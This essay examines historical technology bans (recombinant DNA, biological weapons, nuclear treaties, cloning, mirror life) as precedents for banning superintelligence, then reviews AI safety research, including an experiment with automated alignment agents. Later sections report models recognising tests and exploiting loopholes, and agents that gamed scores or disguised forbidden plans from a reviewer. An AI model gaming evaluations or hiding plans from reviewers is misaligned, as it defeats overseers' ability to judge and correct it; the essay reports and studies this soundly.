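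Von Neumann's examples were all useful technologies. He thought energy might be free within a few decades. Electronic machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes already ran for long periods with only a few errors a day or week, and he expected them to take over much industrial control and planning. He also expected people to intervene in the climate within a few decades, for example by spreading a thin layer of coloured matter on the polar ice so that it would absorb more sunlight and melt. This would cost about as much as building a railway system, and the same knowledge could be used for climatic warfare. He concluded that the danger lay in technological power as such rather than in any one perverse invention.

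Von Neumann's essay leaves out machine intelligence, although he knew how fast computers were improving. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a short address on weapons research, he estimated that their overall capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which makes a thousandfold increase in a decade. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his close friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), recalled a conversation about accelerating progress, which seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. People now quote this remark more often than the essay. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by shooting off to infinity. Later writers used the word for the moment when machines overtake people. Ulam mentions only technology and changes in the way people live, and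 he leaves it unclear which of the two men chose the word.

### Why he thought a ban would fail

Von Neumann called prohibition a "pseudosolution" and gave four arguments against it. The first was that the parts of technology, and the sciences underlying them, are so intertwined that in the long run nobody could suppress one part without ending all technological progress.

He also thought it impossible "to separate the lions from the lambs", because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together. His evidence was that governments had worked hard to keep classified military science separate from open science, but had succeeded for only perhaps half a decade at a time. He guessed that a division between useful and harmful subjects would dissolve within about ten years. This is a worse problem for a ban, which has to last, than for military secrecy, which may only need to give an army a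 lead of a few years.

Von Neumann argued that a ban on a technology with military value would have to be worldwide, because that value rewards cheating. But he thought an authority strong enough to enforce the ban everywhere could exist only if nations had already settled the quarrels that made the technology dangerous. He could point to the recent failure of the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States had proposed an international body to own or control all dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union had refused.

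The argument von Neumann considered most important was that prohibiting invention is "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age". He could imagine people accepting a ban only after the disasters they feared had happened and had destroyed their faith in technological civilisation. Even the Second World War had not destroyed that faith, since the worst-hit regions had rebuilt their industries with remarkable energy.

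Von Neumann's argument about culture implies that nobody will adopt a ban, and his other arguments imply that a ban would not work if adopted. He had in mind bans on invention and development, which he thought could hardly be separated from scientific inquiry, so his target was similar to Bill Joy's relinquishment. Most bans that governments have tried are narrower. They forbid people to build, test or own a particular thing, but do not restrict most of the science behind it.

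Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war as an instrument of policy, but he doubted that people's revulsion at the last war would last once they forgot it. The alternative he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", along with new political institutions that he did not try to describe. He thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance. He ended by saying that people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence.

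Von Neumann's authority should not count for too much here. He sat on the United States Atomic Energy Commission and chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles, so he had already chosen in practice to build dangerous technologies. Ulam says that von Neumann's political forecasts before and during the war were amazingly good, but that afterwards he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and it did not come. Ulam suspected that von Neumann reasoned about history too much as if it were game theory. Von Neumann's forecasts of free energy and a controlled climate have not come true either. His arguments against prohibition may still be sound, but they are partly predictions, and governments and scientists have since tested them several times.

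### Biologists stop for seven months

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine genes from the gut bacterium *E. coli* with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned to object that the hybrid might get into bacteria that live in people. Pollack later called the state of virus research a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that funds most such work. Berg held off because he could not say with certainty that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

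Others soon made the technique much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments would suffer. As *Trust in Science* explains, researchers did not know what the new combinations would do. Along with the pause, the signatories wanted a research programme on the hazards, which they asked the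 NIH to oversee.

No inspector checked whether laboratories complied, but Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone did, despite widespread grumbling. The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter, now wanted to resume without the restrictions that one working group had proposed. The molecular biologist Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. On the last morning the meeting agreed overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards, and only four or five people voted against the final statement.

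*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) required more containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Precautions ranged from a ban on eating and smoking in the laboratory to airlocks, showers and incinerated exhaust air. For riskier work, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

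An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and the agency issued full guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines got much of their force from the NIH's power to withdraw money from laboratories that disobeyed. Private companies faced no such threat but complied voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). Congress considered several bills but passed none.

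Fredrickson noticed that the rules restricted the experiments people feared most, which were also the ones that would eventually show whether the fear was justified. Scientists got round this in part by studying the bacteria themselves, and by breeding strains of which only about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. By 1977 they had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that most such experiments were by then unregulated and that some were taught in good high schools. By 2004, Berg could point to hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health.

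This is weak evidence against the argument from the unity of science, because researchers stopped two kinds of experiment while the rest of biology carried on. They stopped for only seven months, and von Neumann was talking about the long run. The division between safe and dangerous work did fade within a few years, much as he predicted, but it faded because nearly all the experiments thought to be dangerous turned out to be safe. This doesn't show how long the rules would have lasted if the danger had been real and the forbidden experiments profitable.

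His argument about culture holds up less well. Leading scientists asked for restraint before any disaster, and their competitors complied. It probably helped that everyone expected to resume the work. Berg thinks the process worked because the researchers themselves raised the alarm and reached a settlement before a permanent opposition formed. He doubts it would work for disputes involving commercial interests or deep ethical disagreement, and AI involves both. The organisers also narrowed the agenda by leaving out biological warfare, which turned out to be the use that mattered most to at least one government.

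### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. It forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological and toxin weapons, but allows them to keep germs for protective and other peaceful purposes, so research on vaccines and on defence against attack has continued. This is one of the clearest examples of von Neumann's point that useful and harmful technologies cannot be separated, because a flask of anthrax bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it.

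Imperiale and Casadevall write that the treaty has 188 parties but no provisions for verification, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify. Diplomats spent the late 1990s drafting a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would learn commercial and military secrets without reliably catching violators.

At the close of the Asilomar meeting, a member of the Soviet delegation said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. His government was by then building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian laboratories. The programme's tens of thousands of employees worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and used the new genetic techniques. In April 1979 anthrax spores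 escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Here von Neumann's argument about enforcement holds up well. The forbidden weapons had military value, no authority could inspect the laboratories, and the Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty, broke it for about seventeen years. A defector and the collapse of the Soviet state ended the secrecy, and a treaty cannot bring about either.

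Imperiale and Casadevall nevertheless regard the convention as a success, because no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological agent in the convention's first fifty years. This is true and important, but non-use is a low standard for a treaty that forbids even possessing the weapons. States also had other reasons not to use them, including the risk of infecting their own people and the threat of nuclear retaliation.

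Whether a ban with one large violator has failed depends on how much damage the violator can do. Soviet biological weapons killed people in Sverdlovsk but, as far as anyone knows, nobody else. A single secret project that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could defeat the purpose of a ban even if every other country obeyed it.

### Nuclear bans without a world government

Von Neumann died in February 1957. Later that year, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects civilian nuclear plants. It has far less scope than he thought necessary, since it cannot compel anyone and can only report violations to the United Nations Security Council. Governments have also agreed to a series of partial bans, with very different ways of checking compliance.

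| Agreement | What it forbids | How parties check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal test moratorium, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | No agreed inspections | Lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Each country's own satellites and detectors | The same three countries moved their tests underground. France and China never joined, and tested in the air until 1974 and 1980 |
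| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for every party except five recognised nuclear powers | IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and have weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal and built them |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear test explosions | A worldwide network of seismic, sound and radiation sensors | Not formally in force by 2025, but only North Korea had announced a test since 1998 |

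None of these agreements stopped weapons research. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after the 1963 treaty, and weapons designers learned what they needed from underground explosions. American laboratories gave up explosive testing in 1992 and turned to computer simulation and to experiments that do not set off a chain reaction.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty matters most here because it tries to keep the peaceful and military uses of a technology apart permanently. It allows most members to have nuclear power but not nuclear weapons, although an enrichment plant can make material for either. This separation has sometimes failed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq, a party to the treaty, hid a weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

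Still, in 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and by 2025 only nine did. The treaty explains only part of this, since many countries were protected by an ally's weapons and did not need their own. But the division between civilian and military use has lasted more than fifty years, rather than the ten or so von Neumann expected, even though the great powers remained rivals. This is the best evidence against his claim that effective enforcement would require an authority so powerful that the underlying problem would already be solved.

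Nuclear weapons are unusually easy to police. A bomb needs rare materials from large industrial plants, and seismometers can detect an underground test from thousands of kilometres away. Applying the example to AI requires something equally conspicuous to monitor, and specialised chips are the usual candidate.

The treaties also placed few limits on the countries that were ahead. The five recognised powers kept their weapons, and most of the restrictions fell on countries without them. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop those in the lead from building something none of them had yet built. The nearest nuclear precedent is probably the 1963 test ban treaty, which did restrict the leading powers. They accepted it partly because they could still test underground.

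Public alarm made the 1963 treaty easier to reach. An American test in 1954 had showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, radioactive material from tests was turning up in milk, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments. These events fell far short of the general disillusionment that von Neumann thought necessary. Each treaty was also a limited response to a particular opportunity, which is more or less the kind of small, correct decision he recommended in place of prohibition. He seems to have missed that some of these decisions might be bans.

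### Cloned and edited children

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult's cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings. Dozens of countries later outlawed reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. Twenty years later the United States still had no federal law on the matter.

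Cloning has no international inspectors either. National authorities license fertility clinics, funding agencies refuse grants, and prosecutors can act in countries where cloning is a crime. A company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby but never offered proof, and nobody is known to have produced one since.

Related research has continued all this time. Scientists in Oregon derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018. The permitted research and the forbidden act use much the same technique until someone places an embryo in a womb. The law forbids that step, and the ban has held for almost three decades. The underlying science is as intertwined as von Neumann thought, but lawmakers have still been able to forbid one use of it.

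Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to try this in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. These conditions closely resemble those in the Statement on Superintelligence.

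This restraint lasted just under three years. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not reported him. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later banned the practice in its criminal code. In some countries, including Britain, scientists may still edit embryos for research under licence, provided nobody implants them.

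Pressure to pursue heritable editing continues. In 2025 several scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on it. That year an American company, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to find out whether editing embryos could be made safe. Demand for editing is broader than demand for cloning, because many parents would like to spare their children an inherited disease, while hardly anyone needs a cloned child.

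Both cases count against von Neumann's argument about culture. Legislators banned reproductive cloning within a few years of its becoming thinkable, before anyone was harmed, mostly because people found it repugnant. One could reply that people treat the making of children as a special case. The industrial ethos von Neumann described applies more naturally to machines, and repugnance towards AI is less common, though it may be growing.

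### Mirror life, a ban in advance

The closest biological parallel to superintelligence is a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. For years some biologists considered making one an attractive long-term project.

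In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants without provoking much of an immune response, because immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might not be able to attack them either. If the bacteria spread, they could cause lethal infections across much of the living world. Some of the scientists had changed their minds about mirror bacteria, and some had themselves been working towards mirror cells.

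They asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support work aimed at creating them. They thought the capability was at least a decade away. Their proposal is a conditional prohibition, meant to prevent a catastrophe that nobody could observe first and correct afterwards.

Since then, biologists have mostly held meetings about the question. They discussed it in February 2025 at a conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, which Imperiale and Casadevall mention as a forum for newer dangers, and again that year in Paris and Manchester. They widely agreed that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but found it harder to agree on which steps towards one to rule out. Chemists want mirror-image proteins for drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machine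 that assembles proteins, would make such drugs much easier to produce, but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some scientists wanted to rule it out, while others thought this would give up useful medicine to avoid a remote danger.

A ban on the final product is easy to state, but research towards it stays useful almost until the product is built. An early limit would therefore rule out a lot of good research, while a late one would leave a violator with little work left to do. Von Neumann would have recognised this problem, and it also applies to a ban on superintelligence, since the systems just short of it may be the most valuable ones.

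So far the mirror-life case shows that experts can agree on restraint without a disaster to prompt them, even when it conflicts with some of their own ambitions. It is little evidence of whether such restraint will last, because in 2025 no binding international rule existed, nobody could build the organism, and few people stood to lose much money by leaving it alone.

### Do bans last only where nobody minds?

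Selection bias affects nearly all the precedents. Countries are more willing to ban things they do not much want, and such bans are easy to keep. The bans that survive therefore tend to be the easy ones, and counting them makes prohibition look more effective than it is. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers doubted their military value and the United States already had nuclear weapons. There is little demand for reproductive cloning. Neither case can show what would happen if companies and governments badly wanted what was banned.

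There is also a bias in the other direction. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that history contains more technological restraint than people remember, because technologies abandoned early are less visible than those that went ahead. Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes a similar case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which lists technologies that people have held back despite strong incentives. One is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills several hundred thousand people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s until the 2000s, which may have led to many deaths.

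Looking only at cases where demand was strong reduces the selection problem. Molecular biologists badly wanted to use recombinant DNA, yet they accepted a seven-month pause followed by several years of strict rules. The Soviet military wanted biological weapons and violated the ban on them. Many governments considered acquiring nuclear weapons, and most decided against it, under a system that included inspections, security guarantees from allies and considerable pressure. These cases are few and mixed, but they suggest that a ban on a technology that people badly want can work for decades if violations are visible and the parties get something in return, and that a ban without any checks is much less effective.

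Von Neumann's general claim is therefore too strong. Countries restricted nuclear weapons and cloning without ending technological progress, and legislators did not wait for catastrophe. But his argument about enforcement is still serious for technologies with military value that a state can develop in secret. How well it applies to superintelligence depends on whether other countries could detect the work and whether rivals such as the United States and China would trust what they detected.

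Von Neumann's alternative to a ban was a long series of small decisions. Some of those decisions will be wrong, and people can survive the wrong ones only if they have a chance to correct them. This weakness matters more for superintelligence than for the technologies he discussed. He drew hope because humanity had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble". But any species able to discuss its record has survived all its earlier tests, so the record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

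Governments may also stop wanting a dangerous technology. A government that wants superintelligence presumably expects to control it. If its own scientists convinced it otherwise, superintelligence would lose most of its military appeal, much as biological weapons did for American planners who could not rely on the wind. Research on the danger could therefore make a ban easier to maintain, provided that the results are alarming enough and rival governments believe them. Reassuring results would make a ban harder to maintain and would also weaken the case for one.

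## What has research on the risk achieved?

Organised research of the kind I. J. Good proposed in 1970 was slow to start. A few small private groups took up the subject around 2000, but the main professional society for AI researchers did so only in 2008. Enough research has been done since then to ask whether it has made people less uncertain about the danger, whether its methods work, and whether it has changed anyone's decisions.

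### A sceptical panel and a popular letter

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up a panel on long-term AI futures while president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The panel had separate groups for near-term concerns, speculative long-term outcomes, and law and ethics (Horvitz 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). Its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman 2009), described the members as sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The long-term group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. It also saw value in research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could show how likely one was.

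The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The chairs chose the place partly for its symbolism, but stressed that the biologists had paused a fast-moving field, while many AI scientists were disappointed by the progress of theirs. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, later recalled a general feeling that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. Research on the danger had little to do with their growing concern.

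In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, proposed changing the field's goals. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) starts from the usual design for an intelligent system, in which people supply a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, and the system looks for actions that maximize the expected score. If the score depends on only some of what people care about, the system will often push the rest to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower the score. Wiener's bottle factory went wrong in this way, because its instructions covered the number of bottles but not whether anyone wanted them. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

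Russell concluded that researchers should stop pursuing pure intelligence and build intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He compared this to fusion research, in which containment is part of the subject. One technique he suggested was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people value from what they do. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning would learn that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want any itself. Russell expected difficulties because people are inconsistent and weak-willed, but he thought companies would have good economic reasons to solve these problems. He also remarked that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which seemed to him infeasible and misdirected.

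The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, turned this into a public cause with an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter recommended more research to make increasingly capable systems do what people want, and did not ask for limits on anyone. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, dates the letter to 11 January 2015 and counts just over 70 initial signatories. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. They included Russell, Horvitz, Hinton, LeCun, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. People who agreed on little else could sign it, because more research would not have stopped any of their existing work.

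The entrepreneur Elon Musk responded with a pledge of $10 million. The institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years, an average of just under $190,000 each (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The grant-maker Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this. The institute set aside $1.5 million for a research centre at Oxford and Cambridge (Oxford Martin School, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*) and kept $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.

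Three of the projects tried to teach machines to infer human preferences from behaviour, much as Russell had proposed. Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, received a grant to study how a system could recognise situations its designers had not foreseen. MIRI received one to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the institute, compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is to maximise acceleration and the second is to steer. He took for granted that somebody would build advanced AI, which shows how far the programme was from supporting a ban in 2015.

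### Is the danger any less uncertain?

The best source on this question is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety. It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and made no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes faster than evidence about its effects arrives, so governments risk adopting useless rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait for proof.

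The evidence on some dangers has improved a great deal. The AAAI panel imagined malicious software that could learn and recommended work on defences, although its members knew of no such attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups now use general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues still cannot tell whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such AI, but the debate is now about something people can measure.

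Much less is known about the danger that would justify a ban on superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause this, though they were improving in relevant ways. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, according to the summary on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence from before December 2025, several months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company. OpenAI could still stop the agents, so the incident was not a loss of control in this sense, but it makes their judgement about existing systems less reassuring than it was in February.

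Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often recognise when they are being tested and more often exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability might go unnoticed until after release. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and safe models pass a test 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass 30% of the time, a pass raises the odds that the model is safe to about three to one. If dangerous models can recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, the odds stay close to even, so a pass provides almost no evidence of safety.

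Researchers also cannot say how soon the problem will become serious. The same report's scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to much faster progress. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international agenda published in July, still lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities.

Research has therefore not narrowed disagreement on the central question, and experts may well be more divided than they were in 2009. The AAAI panel was fairly confident then that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and if that confidence was unjustified, wide disagreement is an improvement. But research has so far given little help to a government waiting for it to settle whether superintelligence is safe. The biologists of 1975 got an answer within a few years because they could study the bacteria they were worried about, whereas nobody has a superintelligence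 to study.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The programme has done better at producing methods. The most ambitious recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which has tried to get AI systems to do alignment research. In April 2026 it announced an experiment in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which asked how alignment could keep up with models that were already helping to build their successors. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report the experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and found that the agents did better than human researchers.

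A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that other researchers had already learned to measure, and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train each one out of a small model.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
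| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States under pressure what it privately knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
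| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. A second AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program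 scored the result. All five agents could read the outcome before their next attempt.

Each failure had between three and five benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test tasks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the appropriate root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark. The program also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

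The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost every version of a separate audit, in which an AI system tries to provoke the model over several rounds of conversation. Agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find methods that carried over to others.

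For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing their own methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic says that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the safety score without harming the model's other abilities.

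According to the paper, this is not a direct comparison, mainly because the experimenters ran each human idea as submitted, while the agents saw their scores and tried again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each receive a slightly random score, the highest score will overstate how good that method is. The 6.4 hours also understate the agents' work, because five agents working for that long amounts to about 32 agent-hours. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than the people tested, given more time and stronger incentives than a day's pay.

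An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a person. Five agents working for two full days therefore cost at most $960, not counting the training chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine what the agents find. In their experiments, 30 runs that started from the human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

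The agents were not especially inventive. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the small model generate better answers and learn from them, which builds on a published technique. Removing the survey of existing research seemed to hurt their results more than removing internet access did, though the experimenters ran each variation only once. This suggests that the agents were mostly good at trying out, combining and tuning what people had already discovered. Much useful research is of this kind, but it is less promising for problems with little existing research.

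The agents also cheated occasionally. A check of 1,601 attempts found 39 that broke the rules. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. But the agents were not trying very hard to escape notice, as the paper acknowledges. A system that tried harder might have left fewer traces.

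In the part of the experiment most relevant to superintelligence, a weaker model helped to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the agents had been optimising for that audit, which covers only these failures. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, and an intelligence explosion might open much larger gaps between generations.

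Chen, Wen and Kirchner give a bolder account of the experiment on Anthropic's blog, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's more cautious title is closer to what they found. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and their methods work only on failures that somebody has already noticed and can measure. For such failures, though, the experiment is good evidence that alignment research works and may soon become much cheaper.

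### Have developers changed what they do?

Research on dangerous capabilities has affected how companies release models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. These documents set out what a company plans to do as its models become more capable, and in them companies often promise to take certain precautions if a test finds a certain ability. By 2026 companies had also shelved some releases after worrying test results.

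Most of this influence depends on the companies' consent. Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management as voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. They also point out that developers have reasons to withhold information and are under pressure to move quickly. Research has mostly changed decisions about the conditions under which a company sells a model, and much more rarely decisions about whether it builds a stronger one. In the report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, called the gap between the pace of AI and people's ability to put safeguards in place a critical challenge. Wiener had asked for human understanding to keep pace with the machines, and by this account it has not.

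### How much money goes to safety?

Research might have achieved more with more money. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up from $410 billion in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. Nobody publishes a comparable total for safety research, but the largest public programmes indicate the scale. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research, and in July the British government's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment. Together these come to about $60 million, less than a six-thousandth of the four companies' capital spending in 2025.

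The comparison exaggerates the imbalance. The companies' data centres also run ordinary cloud services, and the safety figure leaves out AI companies' own safety research, which is probably much larger than the grants. The two fields also spend money on different things. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, while much safety research consists of a few people studying an existing model. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. A shortage of researchers takes years to fix even with unlimited funds, though automated researchers might fix it faster.

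Still, some of the most relevant safety research needs computing power that companies also want for their products. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that would try to work out how to align superintelligence within four years. The team broke up in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, said on leaving that it had been struggling for computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to shiny products. He moved to Anthropic, where he co-authored the experiment on weak and strong models. Most AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted more safety research, so the shortage does not seem to come from a lack of interest in the field.

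### The method that made chatbots sell

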